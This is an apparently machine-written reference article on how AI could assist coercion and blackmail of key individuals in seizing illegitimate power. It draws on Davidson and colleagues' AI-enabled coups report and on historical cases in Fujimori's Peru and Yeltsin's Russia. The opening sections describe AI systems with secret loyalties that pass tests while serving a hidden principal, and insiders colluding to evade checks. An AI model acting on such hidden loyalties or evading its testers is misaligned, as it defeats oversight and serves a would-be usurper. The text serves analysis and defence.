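# AI-assisted coercion of key individuals as a route to illegitimate power

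## How coercing a few people could bring someone to power

Nobody can take or hold a country alone, so someone who seeks illegitimate power needs certain key individuals to act, approve, or at least say nothing. Illegitimate power is power gained or kept by breaking or evading the rules that are supposed to confer and limit it. The key individuals might include a general with troops near the capital, a judge who will rule on an emergency decree, or an engineer with the right access at an AI company. Some will help out of conviction or greed. Others may be coerced, which means they are made to act against their will by a threat of harm. AI-assisted coercion is the use of artificial intelligence to find, sort or fake material for such threats.

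Blackmail is coercion by threatening to disclose damaging information. Kompromat, a Russian word, is compromising material, true or false, that someone keeps or uses to control or ruin a person. Leverage is a broader term for anything that makes a person open to pressure, such as a secret, a debt or a relative within the coercer's reach. Secret services have long recorded leverage in dossiers, files that combine information about one person from many sources. Compiling a dossier used to take clerks, informers and time. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to read, summarise and write, can do much of the clerical work, but how far that helps a would-be ruler depends on the rest of the work.

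### Why taking power needs other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators depend on others. Soldiers supply force, civil servants carry out orders and a large workforce keeps the economy going, so many people hold a little power and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Such refusals have mattered in the past. In 1973 the US attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon, and soldiers have often declined to take part in coups.

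A plotter may need to win over only a few people. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who treats a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, and each wants to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore have to make everyone believe that everyone else has already accepted the new rulers. They seize the radio station, announce a victory that sounds plausible, and rely on the lack of opposition to confirm it. Plotters also commonly call a meeting of senior officers, declare that all present have agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. Davidson thinks that a tenth of an army could be enough if it took the main buildings and threatened the key commanders into silence. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by even smaller forces,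 including the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Coups like this are very rare in mature democracies. An executive coup is more likely there, in which an elected head of state removes the checks on the office one by one, filling courts and legislatures with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. An executive coup is slower and involves more people, but at a given moment it may depend on one court ruling or a few votes. The leader may then be able to intimidate a judge they cannot replace.

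Advanced AI could remove much of this dependence on people, and that is the main concern of Davidson and colleagues. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they think the people most likely to use such systems for a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. (A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models.) They name three risk factors:

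- Singular loyalty: a leader could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that obey that leader alone, where a human soldier or official might balk.
- Secret loyalty: someone, most plausibly a lab executive, could build systems that pass every test and appear to serve the institution while working for a hidden principal.
- Exclusive access: a few people could keep for themselves hacking, weapons-design or strategic abilities that nobody else can match.

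The risk factors reinforce one another. For example, an executive whose research staff consists of loyal AI systems could order them to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models, without any human involved who might notice.

This argument rests on scenarios, and Davidson and colleagues say that all three risk factors require AI far more advanced than what existed in April 2025, when they wrote. The two kinds of loyalty also require governments and armies to have deployed such systems in important roles, but armies, courts and ministries still depend on people.

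Coercion seems a natural addition to the paths to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. A plotter who cannot yet replace someone who might refuse can try to make the consequences of refusing too severe for that person to accept. Their list, which they do not claim is complete, leaves out blackmail. So do the three further paths they considered and set aside: a company that outgrows the state, extremely potent persuasion, and the deliberate release of a power-seeking AI. The closest they come is a footnote that lists "intimidation of key personnel" among the reasons why the rest of an army may stand aside.

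Coercion could also help to bring the replacement about. For example, a coercer could threaten whoever approves the rules that decide whom a military AI system obeys. Davidson told AXRP that secret loyalties would be easiest to plant if the staff who shape a model's behaviour late in its training colluded with the staff who test it for hidden aims. Such employees are insiders, people with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several people review all code that goes into a model, but concede that two of them might conspire. They could do so out of fear as well as shared ambition. A coercer might also want an insider to hand over model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever has them run it. Or the coercer might want algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better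 or cheaper. Researchers carry much of this knowledge in their heads.

### The work that blackmail involves

Blackmail takes five steps: finding damaging material, checking it, making a credible threat, getting the target to comply, and keeping the arrangement secret. An LLM can take over the reading and writing, which make up much more of the work in some steps than in others.

Finding damaging facts about someone is nearly all reading. The facts tend to sit in correspondence or financial records, among a mass of irrelevant text, so the search used to be limited by the number of trusted people available to read it. AI loosens that limit considerably. According to figures from January 2025 that Davidson and colleagues cite, GPT-4o wrote about 117 tokens (words or fragments of words) a second and read even faster, while a fast human reader takes in fewer than ten words a second. An organisation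 can also run many copies of a model at once.

An LLM can help check compromising material by comparing names, dates and sums across thousands of documents. But interpreting an ambiguous message may require a witness, or information that nobody wrote down. Mistakes hurt the coercer, since a target who receives a threat based on one has little to fear and now knows that someone is looking for damaging information. A coercer who fakes the material doesn't have to search for it, but needs an audience that will believe the fake.

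AI can draft a threat, but the threat's credibility depends more on the sender's position and past conduct than on its wording. The target has to believe that the sender holds the material, will release it if the target refuses, and will hold it back if the target complies.

Obtaining the act happens out in the world, when a judge signs or a general keeps troops in barracks. Software can confirm a vote that leaves a public record. If the coercer wants silence, there is nothing to do but wait. Secrecy, too, depends on how people behave over months or years, though automation gives some indirect help, because a search that employs no clerks leaves no clerks who might talk. (Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about weapons development without human workers who could blow the whistle.)

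The steps that are easiest to automate are finding and checking material to use against a target, and drafting the threat. Even if these steps take the coercer almost no effort, the target still has to decide whether to comply, and will know about the coercion afterwards.

### When a target gives in

A simple model shows what the target has to weigh. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let E be the harm that exposure would do to the target, and C the cost of complying, which includes guilt and legal risk. Let q be the chance of exposure after a refusal and r the chance of exposure after compliance. Refusing then costs the target qE on average. Complying costs C + rE, because the secret may come out anyway. The target complies if complying is the cheaper of the two, which rearranges to:

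(q − r)E > C

Take E = 100, C = 30 and q = 0.8. If compliance lowers the chance of exposure to r = 0.2, the left side is 60, which exceeds 30, so the target complies. If compliance lowers it only to r = 0.6, the left side is 20 and the target refuses. The secret is just as shameful in both cases, and the coercer is just as likely to publish after a refusal. The decisions differ only because the coercer's promise to stop is less reliable in the second case. With these values of E, C and q, the target complies when r is below 0.5 and refuses when it is above.

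Such a promise is hard to make credible, because the coercer can keep a copy, no court will enforce the bargain, and success with one demand encourages another. Suppose the target in the first case (r = 0.2) expects two further demands of the same size. The total loss from complying is then 90, well above the 60 from refusing, so the target does better to refuse at the outset. Criminals who steal data and demand payment for not publishing it, a practice called data extortion, face the same difficulty. Faked material may make this worse, because whoever can fabricate a recording today can fabricate another next month, so complying gives little protection and r rises towards q. A plotter who needs only one act on a particular day is probably better placed than most blackmailers, since the target can hope that the demand will not recur.

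Exposure after a refusal is also less certain than it looks. Publishing the material doesn't get the coercer the act they wanted, uses up their leverage and may lead investigators back to the source. A target who thinks this through calmly might put the chance of exposure, q, well below 0.8. But a coercer with many targets has a reason to ruin one of them, because the others will then believe the threat.

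Defenders can also influence each term. An employer that treats staff leniently when they disclose their own secrets lowers E, and reliably punishing officials who do a coercer's bidding raises C. Many organisations run insider-threat programs to prevent, detect and respond to harm done by insiders. Some governments use continuous vetting, in which automated, ongoing checks on people with security clearances replace a review every few years. Both measures can reveal leverage before a coercer uses it.

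The formula leaves out panic and pride, and no real target knows q or r. It also leaves out the target's third option of telling someone about the threat.

### How many targets can keep a secret

Suppose each target independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the approach (this figure is also invented). The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of targets. That is about 60 per cent for 10 targets, just under half for 14, and about 8 per cent for 50.

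The result is sensitive to the assumed 5 per cent chance that a target reports. If the chance were 1 per cent, 50 targets would all stay quiet about 60 per cent of the time. The formula also makes the strong assumption that targets decide independently. Officials who work under the same frightening regime will tend to keep silent together, which makes complete silence more likely than the formula implies for the same average rate of reporting. A report also does damage only if it reaches somebody able and willing to act on it, and a coercer who already controls the police can prevent that.

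Still, by this arithmetic, cheap dossiers alone probably do not make mass blackmail practical for a plot that has to stay hidden. Ruining one target to convince the rest also risks exposure, because it reveals that somebody is blackmailing officials. Automated search may be more useful for choosing targets. A plotter could examine thousands of people and approach only the three whose secrets are worst and whose cooperation matters most.

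For the same reason, rules that spread a decision over more people offer some protection. Davidson and colleagues propose that orders to military AI systems pass through several officials, or need the approval of several, so that no one person can direct enough force for a coup. A coercer then has to approach more people, any of whom might report it.

### Silver or lead

Threats are often combined with bribes. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models a pressure group that can use both. The title means "silver or lead?" and refers to the choice Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials between taking a bribe and being shot. The model also covers nonviolent threats, such as legal harassment and smear campaigns in the media, and a threat to disclose a secret would fit it too.

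In one of their cases, the Colombian guerrilla force FARC demanded in June 2002 that 463 mayors resign, under threat of kidnapping and assassination. Two months later, 222 had resigned and two were dead. Threats can take fewer resources than bribes because they mainly have to be carried out against officials who refuse, while a bribe has to be paid to every official who complies.

The model has two stages. Citizens first choose between a private job, which pays each of them according to ability, and public office. The recruiter takes the ablest person who applies, so the quality of the official depends on how much office is worth to the person who holds it. A pressure group then asks the official for a favour. It offers a bribe b and threatens a punishment p. The official earns a wage w, and granting the favour costs the official c, which may stand for a bad conscience or the risk of getting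 caught. The official accepts if

w + b − c ≥ w − p

or, more simply, if b + p is at least c. A group that wastes nothing sets the two so that they add up exactly to c. Some officials cannot accept, because they are incorruptible or because somebody is watching them, and the group punishes those.

As an invented example, suppose an official's wage is 100, doing the favour costs the official 30, and four officials in five are able to accept. Suppose also that a bribe or a punishment costs the group half the square of its size, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The group's cheapest mix is then a threat of 24 and a bribe of 6. The threat is larger because the group has to carry it out in only one case in five. An official who accepts ends up with 100 + 6 − 30 = 76, and one who refuses ends up with 100 − 24 = 76. If the group could use only bribes, it would have to pay the full 30,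 and the official would end up with 100.

| | Bribes only | Bribes and threats | Threats at half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 | 24 | 26.7 |
| Bribe | 30 | 6 | 3.3 |
| What office is worth to the official | 100 | 76 | 73.3 |
| Smallest favour worth pursuing | 450 | 90 | 50 |

The third row shows the main result of Dal Bó and colleagues, which holds in their model for any costs that rise in this general way. Threats make office worth less even to officials who give in, so people who could earn more elsewhere stop applying, and the public gets less able officials. The second and fourth rows show that bribes shrink when backed by a threat, and that groups with less at stake find it worthwhile to corrupt officials, so corruption spreads. Dal Bó and colleagues offer the smaller bribes as a partial explanation of why special interests seem to spend so little on political influence.

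If AI makes threats cheaper, the last column shows the direction of the effect. However, the group in the model pays for a punishment only after a refusal, while a blackmailer pays for the search in advance, whether or not the target gives in, and can then publish at very little cost. Cheaper search would therefore mostly affect the fourth row, by making it worthwhile to investigate officials whose favours did not previously justify the expense.

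Dal Bó and colleagues extend the model in two ways. In the first, less able officials enforce the law less effectively, which makes threats even easier to use, and a country can end up with only the least able willing to serve. In the second, immunity from prosecution can reduce corruption where courts are poor at telling false charges from true ones, because it protects honest officials from false charges more than it shelters guilty ones, but it has the opposite effect where courts work well. False accusations are effective in the model because the public cannot tell whether they come from the pressure group or an honest prosecutor, and a convincing fake would be effective for the same reason.

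The support for all this is theoretical. Dal Bó and colleagues illustrate their model with anecdotes and do not test it statistically. They assume that the official believes the threat, and that the group makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and holds all the bargaining power. They say the results still hold if the official has some bargaining power. The official can only accept or refuse, and never goes to the police or faces a second demand. These assumptions set q to 1 and r to 0 in the earlier formula, and remove the coercer's difficulty in promising to stop.

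Adding a bribe, b, to that formula suggests why a coercer might pay the target, who now complies if (q − r)E + b > C. The target who refused at r = 0.6, when (q − r)E was 20 and C was 30, will comply for any payment above 10. Money can make up for a promise that the target does not trust. It can also create new leverage if the coercer records the payment, as Vladimiro Montesinos did when he effectively ran Peru's intelligence service in the 1990s.

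## Peru, 1990–2000: Montesinos's payments and videotapes

Officially, Montesinos was only an adviser to Peru's national intelligence service, the Servicio de Inteligencia Nacional (SIN), on a salary he later put at about 1,500 soles a month. The army had discharged him years earlier on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and in the 1980s he worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. In 1990, amid hyperinflation and a Maoist insurgency, Peruvians elected Alberto Fujimori, a political novice. Fujimori had no political organisation of his own and Montesinos still had friends in the army, so Montesinos became the link between the president and the generals.

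In April 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution, with the army's support. Elections returned in 1995, and Peru again had opposition parties, courts, private television and a limit on presidential terms. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) explains how Montesinos got around all these checks, mainly to win Fujimori a third term in 2000. Its evidence is unusually good for a study of corruption, because Montesinos filmed his deals, drew up contracts and demanded receipts for his bribes. Its figures cover 1998 to 2000.

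### What each group cost

| Group | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in the higher courts | $5,000–10,000 | $250,000 (all judges) |
| Legislators | $5,000–20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Owners of the three largest private television channels | $500,000–1.5 million | over $3 million (all channels) |

The figure for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no amounts for 26 of the judges who reportedly took money. Judges in the higher courts seem to have received two or three times their official salaries. Montesinos didn't need to bribe every judge. The Supreme Court decided by majority, so three of its five judges were enough, and in the lower courts he had some power to steer sensitive cases to friendly judges.

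He didn't need most of Congress either. Fujimori's party, Perú 2000, won 51 of the 120 seats in April 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos got twelve opposition members to change sides and recruited five more who stayed in their own parties as informants. (He later told a judge that the party had gone from 54 seats to 64, which doesn't fit with twelve defectors.)

For $500,000 a month, the television station Channel 2 agreed to let Montesinos review each day's news programmes before they aired, and to broadcast nothing about politics without his written approval. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month, five times the combined cost of all the opposition legislators. Tabloid newspapers were cheaper, and one charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

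The SIN's secret budget left Montesinos about $1.1 million a month to spend as he liked, and the armed forces and two ministries supplied about $750,000 more in unrecorded cash. This money did not cover the television contracts, so he also took a cut of state contracts and collected from his partners in arms deals. His bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, put the total inflow in 2000 at $8 million to $9 million a month.

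### Why television cost so much more

One obvious reason Montesinos paid television owners more than judges is that the owners were richer, and a few thousand dollars a month would hardly have tempted them. But their channels were deep in debt, which made the owners more willing to take bribes. McMillan and Zoido think two other reasons mattered more.

The owner of a television channel had more bargaining power with Montesinos than a legislator did. Suppose that silence on every channel is worth $10 million a month to him (the figure is invented), and that he has bought every widely watched channel but one. If the last owner broadcasts the scandals, the money spent on the others is wasted, so that owner can demand a large share of the $10 million. A legislator had no such power, because Montesinos needed only ten out of 69 and could try someone else. He also bought two more than he needed,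 so no single defector could end the majority.

The second is how much was at stake. Enough citizens acting together can force out a government that breaks the rules, but each of them will want to know that others are going to act too. Someone who reads about a bribe in a small newspaper can't tell how many people have heard of it, whereas someone who sees it on the main evening news knows that the whole country has. McMillan and Zoido write V(M, J) for the value of control to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for the judges. Their claim is that

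V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, while V(0, 1) = 0

So controlling the media was useful to Montesinos even without the judges, and he needed it for his control of the judges to be worth anything. An honest judge who wanted to expose corrupt colleagues would have struggled to get press coverage, and Montesinos could have had the tabloids slander the judge. When no major channel covered a press conference held by an opposition presidential candidate, Montesinos remarked that it had "never existed".

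The prices are evidence only of how much Montesinos valued television and how much the owners could extract from him. The way he fell, however, suggests that he didn't overestimate its importance.

### What the recordings did

Montesinos had to give people a reason to keep their side of the deal, because no court would enforce a contract to betray one's party. He usually paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who broke with him gave up future income. The legislators who changed sides also signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Perú 2000, and a "commitment of honour" to take instructions from whoever held the document.

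The hidden camera added proof that was much harder to explain away, because Montesinos made sure it caught the other person accepting the cash. A legislator who later denounced him would be confessing to a crime, but Montesinos would also incriminate himself by releasing the tape. McMillan and Zoido point out that he could therefore carry out his threat to release it only if everything was collapsing anyway.

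Montesinos's promise to keep quiet was more credible than an ordinary blackmailer's because publishing would have ruined him too. The chance of exposure after complying (r in the earlier formula) was therefore low. For the same reason, he was unlikely to publish a tape to punish one defector, so the chance of exposure after refusing (q) was also fairly low. The money probably kept people loyal from day to day, together with their knowledge that they couldn't accuse him without incriminating themselves.

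A tape deters only someone who knows about it. Montesinos told some of his visitors that he was filming, but it isn't clear how many knew. The signed papers may have deterred people more, since everyone knew what they had signed. The tapes also helped Montesinos keep track of who had promised what, and they protected him from Fujimori, who could not safely dismiss someone able to ruin him.

The system was vulnerable to outsiders. Montesinos and the people he paid could not expose each other without incriminating themselves, but anyone else who got hold of a tape could publish it.

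### Bribery and coercion

Most of what McMillan and Zoido document is bribery, and much of it looks like ordinary haggling. Montesinos described offering one congressman $5,000 a month and settling for $20,000. Another legislator negotiated for about three weeks, with her husband's advice, and got $50,000. People who feared for their safety would probably have bargained less hard.

The *Informe Final de la Subcomisión Investigadora de la Denuncia Constitucional No. 6* (2002), a report by a subcommittee of Peru's Congress, reproduces in full the statement Montesinos gave to a judge in July 2001. In it, he goes through the legislators one by one, giving the sums he paid and naming who brought each of them to his office, and mentions no threats against them. However, he had an obvious reason to leave threats out, and he insists throughout that he was following Fujimori's orders.

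Two cases in his statement are harder to classify. One congressman agreed to change sides without payment, at a meeting attended by the heads of the army, navy and air force. Montesinos called this voluntary. Another congressman asked for help with his legal problems. Because Montesinos also controlled the courts, any offer to help carried an implied threat about what would happen if the congressman refused.

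Judges, too, faced both bribery and pressure. After a "reform" in 1995, the government could appoint provisional judges and dismiss them at will, and by 1997 they made up 73 per cent of the judiciary. A provisional judge who refused Montesinos's bribes therefore risked dismissal.

The clearest case of coercion is that of Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, which had begun to broadcast investigations of the SIN and of Montesinos's income. In *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, Felch and Montgomery quote Ivcher as saying that emissaries offered him $19 million for control of his news programme. He declined. In 1997 the Interior Ministry stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which he needed to own a television channel legally, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders beholden to Montesinos. This sequence of a bribe offer, a refusal and then punishment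 is the one in the bribe-and-threat model of Dal Bó and colleagues.

In response to Ivcher's punishment, demonstrators marched in Lima, the country's bishops protested and the US House of Representatives passed a critical resolution. Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after it held a hearing on the case. These consequences help to explain why Montesinos preferred to pay people. When a subordinate suggested sending Ivcher death threats, Montesinos rejected this as clumsy. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he worried about scaring off the other people he dealt with, though they also note that he ran death squads, whose victims were mostly peasants and students.

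Montesinos also blackmailed people outright. SIN agents hid cameras in a brothel, and he used the recordings to pressure the people in them, who reportedly included military officers. After his arrest, judges gave dozens of these tapes to the Catholic Church to return to the people they showed. This spared the victims further harm, but it also means nobody can say how many there were or what they did under pressure. Because bribes left receipts, the surviving evidence probably understates the role of blackmail by comparison.

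### The officers' pledge

Montesinos's hold on the armed forces rested first on his control of promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts. Thirteen of these appointees had been his classmates at the military academy, and one was his brother-in-law. Officers he distrusted risked early retirement.

Montesinos also wanted the officers' signatures. On 13 March 1999 the head of the joint command summoned about 400 officers of the armed forces and police to an auditorium at an air base in Lima. An officer read them a nine-point text, which appears in the Congreso de la República's *Transcripción del vídeo N.° 1370*, the official transcript of a recording of the meeting. The main points stated that the forces had backed the 1992 coup as institutions, so no individual could be held responsible, and that they would defend any member prosecuted over the fight against terrorism.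 These were commitments of honour with no time limit, and anyone who broke the one about the coup would face disciplinary action and a court of honour.

The text described the agreements as unanimous before the officers had signed it. According to the Congreso de la República's *Transcripción del vídeo N.° 1371*, the presenter then called the officers up in order of seniority to stamp and sign a book in which their names were already written in pencil, and reminded them that everything had to stay in the room. This closely resembles the coup plotters' meeting that Davidson described.

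Peruvians came to call the document the *Acta de Sujeción*, or act of subjection. Sigüeñas Alvarado and Lino Paliza (2023), in *Los límites a los derechos fundamentales de los militares en el Perú*, argue that its real purpose was to commit senior and middle-ranking officers in writing and discourage them from obstructing Fujimori's re-election. Sigüeñas Alvarado is a colonel in the Peruvian air force. He and Lino Paliza think that an officer who refused to sign would most likely have received a retirement letter the next day or suffered some other reprisal. They don't describe anyone refusing at this meeting, but they give the example of a general who revealed the existence of an SIN death squad in 1993 and then faced death threats, prosecution on false charges and forced retirement.

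The pledge probably coerced many of those who signed it, but it also promised protection to officers who had taken part in abuses, which gave them their own reason to keep Fujimori in power. Like the tapes, the pledge tied people together by making them share the blame.

### People, staff and time

Fujimori's third term depended on positions held by relatively few people. A rough count gives 48: 17 opposition legislators, three Supreme Court judges, the five members of the National Elections Board, the owners of five private broadcasters and a cable news service, and the 17 top officers. This count assumes that each channel had one owner, though some had more. The whole network included over 1,600 people.

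If each person had a 5 per cent chance of talking, as assumed earlier, the chance of all 48 keeping quiet would be less than one in ten, and the chance of all 1,600 doing so would be practically zero. The network lasted for years even though it was not completely secret. Independent newspapers printed accusations, which Montesinos denied and countered with accusations of his own. Because he controlled the courts and the main channels, the leaks that were bound to come from a network of that size could do him little damage.

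Collecting the information took a large staff. In its 2009 judgment against Fujimori, Peru's Supreme Court described a wiretapping programme called Plan Emilio, in which the government rented buildings around Lima as listening posts and paid people to transcribe the calls of journalists and politicians. Colonel Roberto Huamán passed the results to Montesinos. Fujimori had accepted the charges, so the court took these facts as established without hearing evidence. Sigüeñas Alvarado and Lino Paliza write that the SIN listened around the clock and could draw on 13,500 agents from the armed forces and police, but most of these must have had other duties.

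Monitoring one telephone line for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time listeners, not counting transcription. The video archive took much less work. Huamán ran the filming with an assistant, Manuel Tullume, and a small team, and kept the tapes in a room near the SIN's senior offices. Peru's Congress later held more than 1,600 of them. If each lasted an hour, one person working 40 hours a week could watch them all in about 40 weeks.

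Speech recognition and an LLM could now do most of the listening, transcribing and indexing, but they would have saved Montesinos much less on his other expenses. Running costs and salaries took only about a quarter of the SIN's official budget, or roughly $400,000 a month, while the bribes to judges, legislators and TV channels came to about $3.5 million. Surveillance probably cost more than the budget suggests, since the budget may not have covered all of it, but the bribes were still very likely the larger expense.

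The deals also took much personal effort. Montesinos negotiated with legislators himself, and he told associates that he met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. He relied on go-betweens, and by his account military officers brought him at least six of the legislators. Two men from Channel 4 shared $150,000 for delivering two other legislators, who received $45,000 between them. If those figures are right, introductions by people the legislators trusted cost more than three times as much as the bribes, and it is hard to see how software would have replaced those introductions.

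### September 2000

The bookkeeper, Pinchi Pinchi, brought down the system by taking a tape from Montesinos's office that showed him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. Two honest members of Congress obtained the tape, and one of them played it at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000.

Montesinos told the television owners to play the story down, warning that if he was finished, so were they. He was now openly using the proof of their bribes as a threat. But Channel N, a small cable channel, showed the tape repeatedly. It was the one private channel Montesinos had not bought, and it belonged to the owners of *El Comercio*, an old and financially sound newspaper that valued its reputation. He may have thought the owners incorruptible, or simply decided that a channel with a few tens of thousands of subscribers didn't matter.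 Activists put up large screens in the streets so that people who didn't subscribe could watch. Kouri went on television to explain that the money was a loan, which probably spread the story further. The other channels began to show the tape despite the threat, and once most of the country knew about it, their silence would no longer have helped Montesinos.

The network did not dissolve at once. Montesinos told the judge that the legislators of Perú 2000 met him at the SIN, with the military commanders present, and agreed to defend Kouri. After fleeing to Panama, he says, he spent a day phoning the twelve defectors and got them to block a motion against the leadership of Congress that could have led to Fujimori's removal. If this is true, the defectors still followed his instructions when he could no longer pay them. Fujimori fled to Japan soon afterwards and resigned by fax.

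Exposure doesn't always bring down a government. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma also used files on officials and businesspeople to control them, and in 2000 an opposition politician released secret recordings of his conversations. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma stayed in office. McMillan and Zoido think Fujimori was more vulnerable because the economy had slowed and he had just won an election widely seen as rigged. They also stress that Peruvians could watch the bribe change hands, which was much harder to dispute than an allegation in print. That advantage depends on people trusting video. If convincing fakes had been common in 2000, Kouri might have claimed that the video was fake instead of saying that the money was a loan from Montesinos.

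Prosecutors then used Montesinos's own archive of tapes and receipts as evidence against him, along with testimony from subordinates who wanted shorter sentences. About 1,600 people faced criminal charges. Montesinos, now 81, is still in prison. His sentences include two for killings by a military death squad. In November 2026 a court refused to merge those two, as reported in Cooperativa's *Justicia peruana rechazó excarcelar a Vladimiro Montesinos* (2026), so he will stay in prison until 2037.

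## Russia, 1999: the Skuratov tape and government by compromising material

Eighteen months before the Kouri tape appeared in Lima, Russian state television broadcast a secretly recorded video of a naked man in bed with two prostitutes. The man looked like Yury Skuratov, Russia's prosecutor general, who was investigating corruption among people close to President Boris Yeltsin. The Kremlin had already shown Skuratov the video in private and asked him to resign. He agreed, then changed his mind and complained in public. The fight over his job lasted more than 14 months.

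### The investigation and the threat

Knight (2024) gives the fullest account in *The Kremlin's Noose*. In May 1998 the Swiss prosecutor Carla Del Ponte told Skuratov that she had documents showing that Mabetex, a Swiss company that had renovated Kremlin buildings, had bribed top officials to win the work. Skuratov opened a secret investigation in October. On 25 January 1999 Del Ponte had Mabetex searched, and the next day she phoned him to say that the search had turned up thousands of incriminating documents. Skuratov later concluded that somebody had listened in on the call. Del Ponte also told him that the head of Mabetex had paid the bills on credit cards belonging to Yeltsin and his two daughters.

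Skuratov had other powerful enemies. He was investigating the businessman Boris Berezovsky, a Yeltsin ally, over money missing from the airline Aeroflot. He had also just revealed that the central bank was moving billions of dollars in reserves through an obscure offshore company, as RFE/RL (1999) reported.

On 1 February Yeltsin's chief of staff summoned Skuratov, asked about the Berezovsky and Mabetex cases, and played him the tape. Skuratov agreed to resign "because of health reasons" and went into hospital for several weeks. But only the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, could dismiss a prosecutor general. Its members were regional leaders, many of them at odds with Yeltsin. On 17 March Skuratov told the council that unnamed people had used criminal methods to collect information about his private life and force him out. The council voted 142 to 6 to keep him.

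Knight dates the broadcast to the evening before this vote. CBS News' *Kremlin Sex, Lies And Videotape*, written the day after the vote, puts it late on the night of the vote, which would make it a punishment for Skuratov's refusal to resign quietly. Either way, many members probably knew what was on the tape, because somebody had reportedly given them copies of the full 51 minutes.

The next day Skuratov met Yeltsin, with Prime Minister Yevgeny Primakov and Vladimir Putin, then head of the security service (FSB), present. Putin had already visited Skuratov twice, first to commiserate and then to hint at an investigation into his finances. According to Skuratov's memoirs, Yeltsin promised that nobody would show the film in public again if Skuratov resigned. Skuratov signed a second resignation letter, dated 5 April. He later wrote that he had feared the Kremlin would have him killed if he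 refused.

This bargain lasted two weeks. The Russian columnist Dikun (1999), in *Public Prosecutor Caught in a Trap*, wrote that the Kremlin had promised Skuratov a departure without scandal and let him finish some prominent cases. But he kept working with Del Ponte, while the FSB looked for the women in the video to take their statements. On the evening of 1 April he said on television that he had sent Yeltsin information about Russian officials' Swiss bank accounts. Putin joined a hurried meeting at the Kremlin, and officials summoned a deputy Moscow prosecutor to open a criminal case. The case began at 2 a.m., and Yeltsin suspended Skuratov at 8 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Official Suspended Amid a Sex Scandal*. Skuratov's official phone went dead and strangers replaced his 30 guards.

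Putin and the interior minister then announced on television that experts had identified Skuratov as the man in the video. They also alleged that people his office was investigating had paid the prostitutes as a bribe to him, which made the matter an alleged crime as well as an embarrassment.

The Federation Council still refused to dismiss Skuratov. It voted 79 to 61 in his favour on 21 April, although Yeltsin had spent that week courting the governors with talk of more independence for their regions, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Skuratov Backed by Federation Council a Second Time* (1999). In October it backed him again, by 98 to 52. He did not return to office because his suspension stayed in force while the criminal case was open. A Moscow court found that the deputy prosecutor had opened the case illegally, but the Supreme Court let it continue, according to the Jamestown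 Foundation's *Supreme Court Rules Probe of Skuratov Can Continue* (1999).

The council finally dismissed Skuratov on 19 April 2000, by 133 votes to 10, at the request of Putin, who had just won the presidency. RFE/RL's *Russia* (2000) reported the vote that day. Knight dates the dismissal to August 1999, which conflicts with the October vote. The investigation had already slowed by the time he was dismissed. Skuratov said in a speech the previous October that the authorities had taken leading investigators off the main corruption cases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Prosecutor Gets Pass for Posing with Prostitutes* covered the speech.

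### What is known about the tape

The accounts agree that the tape existed, that state television showed part of it, and that the Kremlin used it to press Skuratov to resign. They disagree or report only rumours on most other points.

Some observers doubted that the man on the tape was Skuratov, but the Jamestown Foundation wrote in April 1999 that few people did. A fake would have required a lookalike at the time. The official identification proves little, since it came from two agencies whose heads were helping to remove him. Skuratov's own speech in March is probably better evidence, because he complained that someone had used criminal methods to obtain "facts surrounding my personal life", which sounds more like a complaint about a real recording than about a fake.

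Nobody has established who made the recording. Before the first vote, newspapers carried a rumour that it was filmed at a government dacha controlled by the FSB. The Atlantic's *How Blackmail Works in Russia* (2017) repeats another rumour, that the head of the state channel got the tape from a man "who looked like the head of the FSB". That would mean Putin, but the phrase is a joke about the official description of the man in the video and not testimony.

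The allegation about who paid the women also remains unproven, because the authorities later closed the criminal case (Jamestown Foundation, *Another Setback for Skuratov*, 2001). Skuratov changed his account of who was behind the campaign. In March he blamed "well-known oligarchs", but by October he blamed the president and his family.

### From secret police to open market and back

Most accounts trace the word kompromat to the jargon of Stalin's secret police. Only the state then kept files on citizens' weaknesses, and by the end of the Soviet period the KGB, the world's largest intelligence agency, held them.

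After 1991 private buyers and sellers also began trading in compromising material, or kompromat. The political scientist Alena Ledeneva devotes a chapter of *How Russia Really Works* (2006) to it, as one of several informal practices in post-Soviet politics and business. In a 2007 piece for Montrose Associates, she explained that Soviet citizens had used personal connections to get scarce goods. Once goods were on sale and money was scarce, people used the same networks for other purposes, including smear campaigns and kompromat in the media. She also describes *krugovaya poruka*, a form of collusion that makes everyone involved guilty. Montesinos's recordings and the Peruvian officers' pledge worked in a similar way.

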